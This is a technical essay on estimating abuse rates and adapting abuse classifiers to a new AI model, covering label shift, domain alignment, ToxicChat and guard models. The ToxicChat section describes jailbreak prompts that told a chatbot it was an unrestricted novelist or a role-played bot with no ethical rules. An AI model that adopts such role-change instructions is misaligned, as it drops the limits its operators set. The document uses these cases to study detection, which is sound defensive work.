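Novelists may ask the assistant for dialogue spoken by a con artist, and security staff may ask for fake phishing emails to train their colleagues. Suppose such sessions make up 5% of benign sessions, and the classifier flags 22% of them because they read like fraud, compared with 2% of other benign sessions. The overall false-positive rate is then 3%.

If the true base rate is 0.1%, the classifier flags 3.077% of all sessions. The company still assumes a false-positive rate of 2%, so its estimate is:

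(0.03077 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0138, or about 1.4%

The estimated base rate is 14 times the true rate. The company would expect 36% of its flags to be correct, but fewer than 3% are. It would correct a score of 0.9 to 0.71, whereas using the true base rate would give 0.15.

With 10,000 sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.8% and excludes the true value. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), which derives tighter intervals for label shift, notes that their guarantee no longer holds once examples of a class look different in the target data than in the source data.

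Because abuse is so rare here, even a small change in the false-positive rate matters. It would have to stay within 0.04 percentage points of 2% on the assistant to keep the estimate between 0.05% and 0.15%. If it fell to 1.5%, perhaps because homework looks nothing like fraud, the estimate would be −0.5%. Chance would hardly ever produce that with 10,000 sessions, so a clearly negative estimate is a useful warning that the false-positive rate has changed. A rise gives no such warning, because the resulting estimate of 1.4% is believable.

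The correction is less fragile at the stricter cut-off, which has a recall of 42% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the new users also raised this false-positive rate by half, to 0.15%, the estimate would be 0.22%. But the rate might rise by more, because well-written dialogue for a fictional con artist could score as high as a real scam.

### Different tactics

The classifier learned to recognise romance scams from messages sent to victims on the messaging platform, which contain invented emergencies and requests for money. A scammer using the assistant might instead ask for a warm reply to someone they met online, and add the request for money later. Suppose recall falls to 12% on the assistant, and 5% of sessions are abusive, the same rate as on the messaging platform. The classifier flags 2.5% of sessions, and the formula gives a base rate of about 0.6%. The company would conclude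 that abuse was an eighth as common on the assistant as on the messaging platform.

The classifier would miss 4,400 of the 5,000 abusive sessions in every 100,000, but the company would calculate from its figures that the classifier had missed about 130. Reading the flagged sessions wouldn't expose the mistake, because 24% of them would be abusive, slightly more than the 21% the company expected.

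### Corrections that made estimates worse

González and colleagues measured this kind of failure on Amazon reviews. In one test, they trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and used it to estimate the share of positive reviews among books. Half the reviews were positive in both categories, so there was no change in the base rate to correct. Expectation maximisation was still wrong by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 6.5 for averaging the classifier's uncorrected scores. Under pure label shift, with the base rate 50 points higher on the target, expectation maximisation reduced the error from 16 points to 2.4.

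When the label-shift assumption is wrong, a stronger classifier reduces the resulting error. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated data in which the distribution of scores changed but the probability of being positive at each score stayed the same. With a weak classifier, an estimator that wrongly assumed label shift put the share of positives at 98%, when the true share was 33%. With a strong classifier, the same wrong assumption gave an estimate of 63%, when the true share was 60%.

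They also estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. People had labelled about 1,150 comments from each platform, and an outside classifier, the Perspective API, scored the rest. The choice between assuming label shift and assuming that scores kept their meaning affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Late in the year, it changed whether Twitter/X or Reddit appeared more toxic.

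In May 2022 the Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores. Toxicity estimates that assumed label shift dropped at once, although the comments themselves had probably not become less toxic that week. A company that rents a classifier could have the same problem after any update.

As a check, Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence for the company if both classifiers were trained on data from the messaging platform, because they might miss the same new tactics.

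### A kind of abuse the source never had

Nobody asked for malware on the messaging platform. If 1% of the assistant's sessions are requests for malware, and the classifier scores them like any other code, it flags 2% of them, the same share as for benign sessions. The overall flag rate stays at 2.078% and the estimated abuse rate stays at 0.1%, although 1.1% of sessions are abusive. If the classifier flagged half of the malware requests instead, the estimate would be 0.7%, which is above the 0.1% rate for the old kinds of abuse but below the 1.1% rate for all abuse.

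Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, formally define open-set label shift as a setting where the known classes may become more or less common but look the same, and one new class appears in the target data. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) gives the example of a face-recognition lock trained on the faces of authorised staff and then presented with an intruder's face.

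Unlabelled data isn't enough to determine how common the new class is without a further assumption. Suppose, for simplicity, that everything on the source belongs to one known class. On the source, 90% of sessions are chat and 10% contain code, while on the target the split is 80% and 20%.

- If the new abuse always involves code, all the chat belongs to the known class. That class must then make up 80/90, or 89%, of the target, and the new abuse the other 11%.
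- If the new abuse also takes place in chat, the known class might make up only half of the target. It would supply 45 of the 80 points of chat and 5 of the 20 points of code, and the new class would supply the rest.

Any share of new abuse from 11% upwards fits the same logs. More logs would measure the 80% more precisely without narrowing that range.

In this example, knowing that the new abuse never takes the form of chat resolves the problem. Garg and colleagues prove that some region of inputs must be free of the new class, but that this isn't always sufficient when there are several known classes. They show that either of two stronger conditions is enough. Under strong positivity, each known class has some inputs that never occur in any other class, including the new one. Under separability, the new class never resembles any known class, and the known classes can be told apart.

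PULSE first estimates how the frequencies of the known classes have changed and resamples the source data to match. It then trains a model to separate the resampled source data from the target data, and treats the target examples that the source doesn't account for as the new class. On seven benchmark datasets, PULSE improved accuracy by 10–25% over earlier open-set methods.

Both conditions are hard to defend for abuse, because people who want malware have good reason to present it as homework. The known classes may also change their appearance at the same time. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that strong positivity is then not enough for any algorithm to guarantee better-than-chance detection. Separability is still enough in principle if every known-class input on the target could also have occurred on the source.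 The paper's method, CoLOR, outperformed other methods most clearly when the new class was a small share of the target, as is likely for abuse.

The assistant also fails that last condition, because its traffic includes pasted contracts and long programs. A detector of this kind would probably report the contracts as a new class, which they are, but someone would still have to read them to learn that they are harmless.

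### Why aligning the platforms can make matters worse

A popular response to such differences is to train an encoder whose output looks the same on both platforms, in the hope that a classifier trained on the aligned source data will also work on the target. Many graph-based methods do this, and OpenAI used a version of it when building its moderation classifier.

The correction causes errors when the two platforms have different rates of abuse. If the encodings have the same distribution on both platforms, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of sessions on both. A classifier that correctly flags the 5% of sessions that are abusive on the messaging platform must also flag 5% on the assistant, where only 0.1% are abusive. At least 49 of every 50 flags on the assistant would be wrong.

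Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_labels − d_encodings)²

Each error is the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong. The term d_labels measures how far apart the two base rates are, and d_encodings does the same for the encodings on the two platforms. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, and the bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_encodings. To get the distance between distributions P and Q, take their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 and calculate:

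d² = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P(x)/M(x)) over cases x drawn from P. When the encodings are perfectly aligned, d_encodings is zero, so the bound is half the square of d_labels.

| Abuse in the training data | Abuse on the assistant | d² for the labels | Bound on total error | Difference in base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.306 | 15.3% | 49.9% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.022 | 1.1% | 4.9% |

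These figures use logarithms to base 2, because Zhao and colleagues state that d² is at most 1. Natural logarithms would give 10.6% and 0.8%. The 50% row matters because teams often balance their training data, as Facebook did with its human labels. The 1.1% in the 5% row is eleven times the share of sessions that are abusive.

The last column gives a tighter bound for perfect alignment, derived by counting. The share of sessions a classifier flags can differ from the share that are abusive by at most its error rate. If it flags the same share on both platforms, its two error rates must therefore add up to at least the gap between the base rates. In the example, the original classifier's error rates are 2.9% on the messaging platform and 2.0% on the assistant. They total 4.9%, and no classifier using perfectly aligned encodings could have a lower total.

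*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound of Zhao and colleagues to any number of classes and to a newer form of alignment, in which the second model receives the classifier's predictions along with the encodings. If the classifier makes no errors on the source, its error on the target must be at least as large as the bound.

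The bound weakens as the encodings are allowed to differ and disappears once they differ as much as the labels do, so it doesn't show that alignment always hurts. It also limits only the sum of the errors. A classifier that never flags anything has a total error of 5.1%, nearly all of it on the messaging platform. It is wrong on only 0.1% of the assistant's sessions, yet it catches no abuse.

Alignment can also fail when the bound is zero. Zhao and colleagues construct two platforms, each with half its cases positive, and show that one simple rule classifies every case on both correctly. Their encoder aligns the platforms perfectly, but it maps the source's positive cases to the same place as the target's negative ones. Any classifier that uses the encoder's output and is right about a case on one platform is therefore wrong about the matching case on the other.

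A milder version of this failure appeared in experiments on images of digits from three datasets with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten training iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. Without target labels, the company could measure only source accuracy and would miss the decline.

### Aligning each class separately

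Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a different goal, called generalised label shift. The encodings of abusive sessions should match across platforms, and so should those of benign sessions, but the proportion of abusive sessions may differ. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves in a related setting that a change in base rates breaks a match between the overall distributions but not a match within each class.

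The company can't match the classes directly because it doesn't know which of the assistant's sessions are abusive. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source so that its classes have the target's proportions, then align the target with the reweighted source. In the example, each abusive source session would get a weight of 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, and each benign one a weight of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05.

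The weights depend on an estimate of the target's base rate, which brings back the original problem. The estimate is reliable if the classes already match, but the weights are meant to make them match. If the novelists and security staff had raised the estimate to 1.4%, the alignment would pull benign sessions towards the abusive ones until they made up the difference between the true rate of 0.1% and the estimate.

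The guarantees are also weak for rare classes. One of the theorems limits how far apart the encodings of a class can be on the two platforms, but the limit depends on the classifier's errors divided by the share of the rarest class on the target. If that share is 0.1%, an error of 0.1% on the assistant is already enough to make the limit meaningless. An encoder can also satisfy generalised label shift perfectly and still be useless, for example by giving every session the same code.

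*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) questions whether data can jointly determine the encoder and the class proportions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) suggests it may make sense to stop looking for such an encoder and use expectation maximisation instead.

In *RLSbench*, the largest test of these ideas, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) started with 14 datasets of images, text and tables that already differed between source and target, for instance because the data came from different hospitals or years. They then changed the target's class proportions by varying amounts, which gave 560 source-target pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs, using 13 adaptation methods.

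The methods often did better than a classifier trained only on source data when the class proportions stayed the same, but nearly all of them did worse than it under the most severe changes. The two reweighted methods from Tachet des Combes and colleagues improved on their unweighted versions but often still did worse than the source-only classifier.

A repair in two steps did better:

1. During training, resample both datasets so that the classes are equally common, using the model's own predictions in place of labels on the target.
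2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions and correct the classifier's scores with them.

The repair often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same. The gain is an experimental finding without a theoretical guarantee, because the second step uses estimators that assume pure label shift and these datasets were built to violate that assumption.

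The first step would probably go wrong on the assistant, where about 96% of the sessions that the classifier flags are benign. Resampling until flagged sessions made up half the data would fill that half almost entirely with benign sessions, which an alignment method would then match to real abuse from the messaging platform.

On text, the source-only classifier with just the second step applied performed best overall. This is encouraging for a company with a text classifier and little time, but the result comes from a single dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity.

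### When the company needs its own labels

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company can learn without any target labels. It studies classifiers that may return more than one label, so a session could be labeled "abusive", "benign" or both. The goal is to include the correct label at least 90% of the time within each class, while returning both labels as rarely as possible.

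Source labels and unlimited unlabelled target data are provably not enough, in general, to correct a classifier for a new product. The proof compares two possible targets with identical inputs. For an AI assistant, sessions containing con-artist dialogue might all come from novelists in one target and all from scammers in the other. The logs would be the same, so a rule that has to work for both targets must often label those sessions "abusive or benign", which gives reviewers nothing to act on.

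An assumption such as label shift or covariate shift removes the ambiguity by ruling out one of the two cases. If the company can't defend any such assumption, it needs target labels. It also needs them under definition shift, because a change in the rules can't be detected from unlabelled sessions. Wu and Resnick go further, saying it is never safe to estimate prevalence with a classifier from another dataset without some human labels.

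A fairly small sample can show which assumption has failed. In each row below, the classifier flags 2.5% of sessions and the formula gives an estimate of 0.64%.

| What differs on the assistant | True abuse rate | Abusive per 100 flagged sessions | Abusive per 1,000 unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 0.64% | 21 | 1 |
| Benign users (false-positive rate of 2.4%) | 0.1% | 3 | 0.2 |
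| Tactics (recall of 12%) | 5% | 24 | 45 |
| New abuse in 1% of sessions, flagged like benign use | 1.6% | 21 | 11 |

Staff could usually tell these four cases apart by reading 100 flagged and 1,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random within each group. If they read only the flagged sessions, they would see the change in benign users but miss the new tactics and the new kind of abuse.

Setting a dependable cut-off takes more. In the method of Han and colleagues, the smallest number of labelled cases per class that gives a usable cut-off is:

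m = log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α), rounded up

Here K is the number of classes, 1 − α is the share of each class that the answer must cover, and δ is the accepted risk that this guarantee fails. For two classes, 90% coverage and a 5% risk, m is 42. The company has confirmed nine abusive accounts, which would guarantee only about 61% coverage. Even that would require the nine to be a random sample of abuse, and they are more likely to be the ones that were easiest to catch.

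At a base rate of 0.1%, the company would have to label about 42,000 random sessions to find 42 abusive ones. The general formula from Han and colleagues, which allows for an unlucky sample, requires nearly 100,000 sessions. If the company wanted a separate cut-off for each of ten kinds of abuse, each occurring in one session in 10,000, it would need 58 cases of each kind, and would have to label about 580,000 random sessions to find them. These are the minimums for having a cut-off at all. Halving the error in its position takes roughly four times as many cases.

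An average over all sessions can hide the need for labels from the new product. In one image test that moved from clip art to photographs, the predicted sets of labels included the correct one 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Calibrating each class separately on source data raised the worst class to 86%. In another dataset, where the move was from sketches to photographs, the same step helped the worst class but lowered the average for the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78%. Nothing in the source data showed beforehand which result would occur.

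Han and colleagues prove their lower limits only for sampling plans fixed in advance, so a company that uses its classifier to choose which sessions to label may need fewer labels. Wu and Resnick recommend sampling by score when one class is rare, as Pinterest does. However, reviewers can't label abuse that hasn't happened yet. If the assistant has 10,000 sessions every three weeks and 0.1% are abusive, reviewers who found every abusive session would still need about three months to collect 42.

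## From social media to chatbots: detectors of abusive language

The company could start from public datasets of abusive language instead of waiting three months for 42 abusive sessions. Researchers have collected these datasets from social media since the mid-2010s, and together they contain hundreds of thousands of posts labelled by people. Early studies tested whether a detector trained on some social platforms works on others. A 2023 study then tested such detectors on prompts to a chatbot, where most did far worse.

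### Training on three sources and testing on others

In *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022) trained detectors on Wikipedia discussions, tweets, and comments from Facebook and YouTube. The simplest detector was BERT, a small language model, trained on all three sources combined. Its macro-F1 averaged 90.8 out of 100 on those sources and 64.7 on eight other datasets.

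Their own method, SCL-Fish, tries to learn what abuse has in common across platforms. It alternates between two steps:

1. Copy the model, train the copy on a small batch from each source in turn, and move the original 5% of the way towards the copy. Over many rounds, this favours changes that help on several platforms at once.
2. Pull the encodings of abusive examples together, whichever platform they come from, do the same for benign examples, and push the two groups apart.

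The second step groups examples by class, so it doesn't force the model to flag the same share of posts on every platform. That matters because the three training sets were 73%, 58% and 11% abusive.

| Test data | Share abusive | Pooled training | SCL-Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with two chatbots | 15% | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| YouTube and Reddit | 50% | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 13% | 67.7 | 67.8 |
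| Reddit | 19% | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| Comments on Fox News | 29% | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| HateCheck, artificial test sentences | 69% | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Gab, a social network | 96% | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| Twitter and Facebook, a new sample | 37% | 54.0 | 55.3 |

SCL-Fish raised the average to 65.4, recovering less than one point of a 26-point loss. Similarity between platforms also predicted the results poorly. The lowest score was on new data from Twitter and Facebook, although both were among the training platforms.

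The highest score came from conversations with chatbots. Users in that dataset were talking to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program, and CarbonBot, an assistant on Facebook Messenger. When they were abusive, they mostly insulted the bot in strong language, much as people insult each other online. The dataset has only 128 abusive examples, but a reader could easily have concluded from the score that social-media detectors were ready for chatbots.

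### Why the scores fall

People attack different targets on different platforms. Khondaker and colleagues found that the most common words in abusive tweets suggested violence and personal attacks, while those on Stormfront named ethnic groups. Abusive comments on Fox News contained few strong words and implied hostility towards a race, a sexual orientation or a politician. A detector that relies on swearing would miss most of these comments.

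Abuse classifiers can perform worse when the targets change, even within one platform. In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) collected 28,000 tweets addressed to British members of parliament and to footballers, half to men and half to women. Their models sorted the tweets into positive, neutral, critical and abusive. On tweets to MPs, a model trained on tweets to footballers scored 57.6, and one trained on tweets to MPs scored 68.2. On tweets to footballers, the model trained on tweets to MPs scored 56.0, and the one trained on tweets to footballers scored 65.4. Gender mattered much less. A model trained on tweets to men did as well on tweets to women as a model trained on tweets to women.

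Abuse was also more common in the tweets to MPs, at 12–13% of random samples compared with 1–3% for footballers. A small trained team labelled the tweets to MPs, and its members agreed with each other more often than the crowdworkers who labelled the tweets to footballers.

Style also varies. The abusive tweets that Khondaker and colleagues trained on averaged 15 words, while the abusive posts in the new sample from Twitter and Facebook averaged 30.

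Some of the differences come from how researchers collect data. About 1% of Wikipedia comments contain a personal attack, yet 11% of the Wikipedia training examples were abusive. The share was far higher among the Twitter examples, partly because several of the original collections began with a search for slurs. On Gab, SCL-Fish had an F1 of 95.8 for the abusive class, lower than the 97.9 that a detector would have scored by flagging every post.

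Finally, datasets define abuse differently. OLID, a collection of tweets, counts swearing as offensive even when it isn't aimed at anyone. AbusEval relabels the same tweets and excludes untargeted swearing, so only the definition changes. Khondaker and colleagues compared SCL-Fish with HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. After further training on each dataset, SCL-Fish scored slightly higher than HateBERT on OLID (81.6 against 80.9) and slightly lower on AbusEval (75.2 against 76.5). They suspect that SCL-Fish fell behind on AbusEval because its earlier training had treated all strong language as offensive.

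Correcting the scores for a new base rate would account only for differences in sampling. A source with similar topics and style might reduce the other losses, except those caused by a different definition of abuse.

### What a few target labels buy

Hangya and Fraser (2023), in *How to Solve Few-Shot Abusive Content Detection*, tested how well a detector performs with four labelled examples per class. They first trained a language model on up to nine English datasets, each with its own labels. To combine the datasets, they treated classification as filling in a blank. The model reads a post followed by "It was" and predicts the next word, which a table for each dataset maps to a label. They then trained the model further on the few target examples.

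Across seven two-class tasks, the older datasets raised the average macro-F1 from 53.9 to 60.0. Across six tasks with finer labels, they raised it from 27.6 to 33.1. The two-class average started low, since random guessing scores about 50. On one task, detecting misogyny in English tweets, the older data lowered the score from 57.3 to 47.8.

The order of training mattered. When Hangya and Fraser mixed the few target examples into the older data and trained on everything at once, the two-class average was 50.8, lower than when they trained without the older data. They attribute this to the large datasets outweighing the small one.

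They also tested one of their detectors on HateCheck. The older data raised its score on derogatory statements from 45 to 62, but lowered its score on harmless sentences that mention a protected group from 27 to 10. Such a detector would be a poor fit for a product where nearly all sessions are benign.

Williams and colleagues first took a model trained on one of their four groups of tweets and gave it labeled examples from another. In almost every case, 125 tweets improved the model notably, and going beyond 500 usually added little. Drawing tweets from more groups also helped more than adding tweets. A model trained on 3,000 tweets spread over all four groups scored 70.1 on the combined test, compared with 61.2 to 67.6 for models trained on 3,000 tweets from a single group. Using all 12,000 tweets raised the score only to 73.1.

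Finding the 125 tweets took more work than labelling them. Williams and colleagues had deliberately enriched the training data with likely abuse, so roughly 20 to 40 of the 125 were abusive. On the assistant, where one session in 1,000 is abusive, 125 random sessions would most likely contain none. If the company instead labelled 125 sessions flagged by its borrowed classifier, about five would be abusive. Even four examples can be hard to find. In a Brazilian dataset that Hangya and Fraser used, only 11 of 12,833 training tweets were labelled racist, so finding four would mean reading nearly 5,000.

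### Sharing models between servers

Pleroma is free software for running a small social network similar to Twitter. Each server has its own administrator and rules, but its users can follow people on other servers, including those that run the better-known Mastodon. Most administrators are volunteers with little time to label posts, so sharing a detector from a server with more labels could help them.

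Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, tested this idea on 30 Pleroma servers with 9.9 million posts. They used simple word-counting models that can run on a very cheap computer. Models trained on 80% of their own server's posts had an average macro-F1 of 84. The average fell to 75 when they were trained on only the first 10,000 posts, and to 52 with only the first 500.

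Some models transferred much better than others. The model from kitty.social averaged 89 on the other servers. The model from an adult-themed server scored 95 on its own server but averaged 69 elsewhere, because 93% of the posts there were about sex, compared with 1.4% on the other servers.

Bin Zia and colleagues therefore built ModPair, which chooses the models to borrow without using any labels from the borrowing server:

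1. Each server publishes a list of its words, weighted by how characteristic they are of its posts.
2. A server compares its list with the others and downloads the models of the three most similar servers.
3. The three models vote on each new post.

This averaged 89, better than the servers' own models, and 83% of the models ModPair chose were among the three that would have worked best. Williams and colleagues likewise found that the more vocabulary two groups of tweets shared, the better a model transferred between them, with a correlation of 0.7. Comparing vocabulary could help with a problem from TraNet's trust experiment, where an operator without labels couldn't tell that Slashdot was a better source than Epinions. However, it can't reveal a difference in rules, because it compares only words.

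The results are probably too optimistic for a new server. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, supplied all the labels, so every server had the same definition of toxicity. Bin Zia and colleagues imitated local rules by marking each server's favourite topic as harmless, which lowered the average score from voting by only 2.2%. That may be because similar servers tend to share a favourite topic. Posts also travel between servers, so a borrowed model may have trained on some of the test posts. The 30 servers were also the largest of 713, so the study only simulated small ones.

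In the more recent *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026), servers jointly train one model. Each server trains on its own conversations and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the result. Posts and labels stay on the server, although the parameters may still reveal something about them. The labels again came from software instead of administrators, so nobody has yet shown that these methods work when there are real disagreements about the rules.

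Leonidou and colleagues also tested the simpler option of showing a large language model a few labelled conversations from a server and asking it to judge new ones. They describe their own system as competitive with the best of these models. A volunteer could set up the simpler option in an afternoon, but would have to send users' conversations to an outside company or run a large model.

### ToxicChat: the same test on a chatbot

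Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, tested existing detectors on what people write to an AI chatbot. They randomly sampled first messages to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, from two weeks in March and April 2023. After they removed the few non-English prompts and those of one or two words, 7.1% of the remaining 10,166 were toxic. Their definition of toxicity covers offensive, sexist and hateful language and some other undesired content. They also marked 1.75% of the prompts as jailbreaks, attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.

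The first test used four existing detectors.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoBERTa, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 | 60.5% |

The first three were usually right when they flagged a prompt, but they missed most of the toxic ones. HateBERT caught many more, but its precision was lower than if it had flagged every prompt. OpenAI's tool did poorly even though OpenAI had trained it partly on examples from its own products.

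For the second test, Lin and colleagues trained the same language model, RoBERTa, on one dataset at a time. The F1 here is for the toxic class alone, so it isn't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6 | 7.9% |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
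| ToxiGen, statements written by GPT-3 | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, sentences from the web | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse, abuse aimed at earlier chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

Training on the older datasets combined worked less well than training on ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone, a form of negative transfer. The least useful datasets probably diluted the best ones. A model trained only on the sixth dataset, which consisted of film reviews, scored zero. A company without labels from its own chatbot could have guessed that film reviews would be useless, but might well have pooled the other five datasets.

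ToxicChat's training half contains only about 360 toxic prompts, yet they were worth more than all the older data together.

### Asking for harm instead of posting it

On social media, an insult works because its target or an audience reads it, so the harmful words are in the post. Nobody else reads a message to a chatbot, and insulting the program achieves little. A user who wants something harmful asks for it, and the harmful words appear in the answer. Lin and colleagues likewise note that people post their views directly on social media but often give a chatbot questions or instructions, which can look friendly.

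Jailbreaks are the clearest example of chatbot misuse that a detector trained on insults can miss. One user told Vicuna that it was the novelist Stephen King, had no restrictions and was free to swear. Another asked it to play an imaginary chatbot called Peebo that had no ethical rules. Neither prompt attacks anyone, so they contain little of what the detector was trained to recognize.

This also explains why Khondaker and colleagues got such good results on conversations with chatbots. Their test data came from ConvAbuse and mostly contained insults to the bot, a behaviour the detectors had already seen on social media. ToxicChat, however, includes people trying to get something from the chatbot, which the detectors had little chance to learn to recognise from social media.

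Correcting for label shift would fail here, as in the example of the romance scammers' new tactics, because toxic prompts look different from toxic posts. If a company assumed that OpenAI's 2023 tool had a recall of 80% on these prompts, the corrected estimate of the toxic share would be about 1% instead of 7.1%.

Toxic prompts were harder to detect from the chatbot's answers than from the prompts themselves. A detector that read only Vicuna's answers had an F1 of 63.3, compared with 72.1 for one that read only the prompts. Reading both raised the score only slightly, to 72.6.

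### How far to trust the ToxicChat figures

In the first round of labelling, Lin and colleagues saved work by treating the 4,668 prompts with the lowest Perspective scores as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial on 720 prompts, this filter had missed one toxic prompt. At that rate it would have missed about ten in the full set, but an estimate based on a single miss is imprecise, and the number could be as high as 60. Any missed prompts would also be ones that a detector trained on online comments rated least toxic, so the test may slightly overstate how well such detectors perform.

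The scores cover only the prompts that people labelled, roughly 13% of which were toxic. They leave out thousands of apparently harmless prompts, some of which a detector might have flagged by mistake, so precision can look better than it would be on all traffic.

The move to chat explains only part of the low recall. Lin and colleagues used the cut-offs that the tools' makers recommended, but noticed that higher scores did go with more toxicity, so lower cut-offs would have caught more of it. OpenAI and Perspective also had their own definitions of what to flag, while the model trained on ToxicChat was trained on labels from the same people who labelled the test set. Its lead over the others therefore reflects training on those labellers' definition as well as on chat.

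Later results support the point about cut-offs. On a revised edition of ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation model of January 2024 had 69.9% recall and 54.8% precision with its cut-off lowered to 0.02. Developers of a new product would need labelled prompts to learn that 0.02 was a good choice. A larger model trained on ToxicChat reached 84.8% recall and 79.8% precision on the same test.

The data also cover only first messages to one chatbot, so they can't be used to test whether a detector would flag a scam script that someone requests in six pieces. Toxicity is narrower than misuse. A polite request for a phishing email may contain nothing offensive, and most of the assistant's nine abusive accounts were used to write phishing emails.

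### Guard models and the end of Perspective

Developers now train guard models on material written for chatbots. One training set, WildGuardMix, has 92,000 labelled examples, including ordinary and adversarial prompts, refusals, and compliant answers. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) still uses ToxicChat as one of its eight tests because labelled real conversations remain scarce.

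Scores on ToxicChat have improved since 2023 but are well short of perfect. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an F1 of 78.6 (interval 75.3 to 82.1) for the model Jev on 5,083 prompts, which is the size of the whole test half. The 2023 score of 72.1 was computed without the prompts that nobody had read, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. ToxicChat has also been public for three years, and newer models may have trained on parts of it.

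Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about definitions. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases where a guard model's classification differed from ToxicChat's label. One cause was jailbreak attempts that the chatbot had refused, so the prompt was harmful but the outcome wasn't. Another was explicit sexual writing, which some safety policies allow and others forbid. To score perfectly on ToxicChat, a model would have to match the judgments of the four researchers who labeled it, even on cases like these, so a company with different rules shouldn't aim for a perfect score.

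Alibaba's Qwen3Guard gives borderline cases a separate label, "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates the model's average score from whichever mode did better on each test. This fairly shows what the model can do once someone has matched it to a policy. But a company with a written policy and no labelled prompts would have to guess which mode fits, and could do worse than the published average.

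Perspective, which labelled the Pleroma posts and filtered the ToxicChat prompts, will run only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to score new text with it. Any platform that relies on it must choose another detector and find new cut-offs, which requires labels. A Pleroma server that borrowed its detectors through ModPair wouldn't have this problem, because it would hold its own copies, at about 3 megabytes each.

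## OpenAI's moderation classifier: starting without labelled traffic

The OpenAI tool that missed most of ToxicChat's toxic prompts came from a project that began with no labelled traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) describes how OpenAI started with public datasets and gradually added its customers' prompts. This remains the best-documented case of an AI company starting from public data.

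### Rare abuse in unfamiliar prompts

Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates, someone would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 examples of self-harm, and about 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

Public datasets had more abuse, but their texts were usually short and often came from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. OpenAI's customers sent much longer inputs, which often contained few-shot prompts (several worked examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete).

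The categories also differed from those in many public datasets, which use broader labels such as "toxic". OpenAI's classifier scores sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment separately, along with three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence). When Markov and colleagues compared it with Perspective, each tool tended to do better on data labelled under its own definitions. For hate on OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier had an AUPRC of 0.80 and Perspective had 0.69. For threats on Jigsaw's test set, Perspective had 0.75 and OpenAI's classifier had 0.61.

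### Synthetic text for the first model

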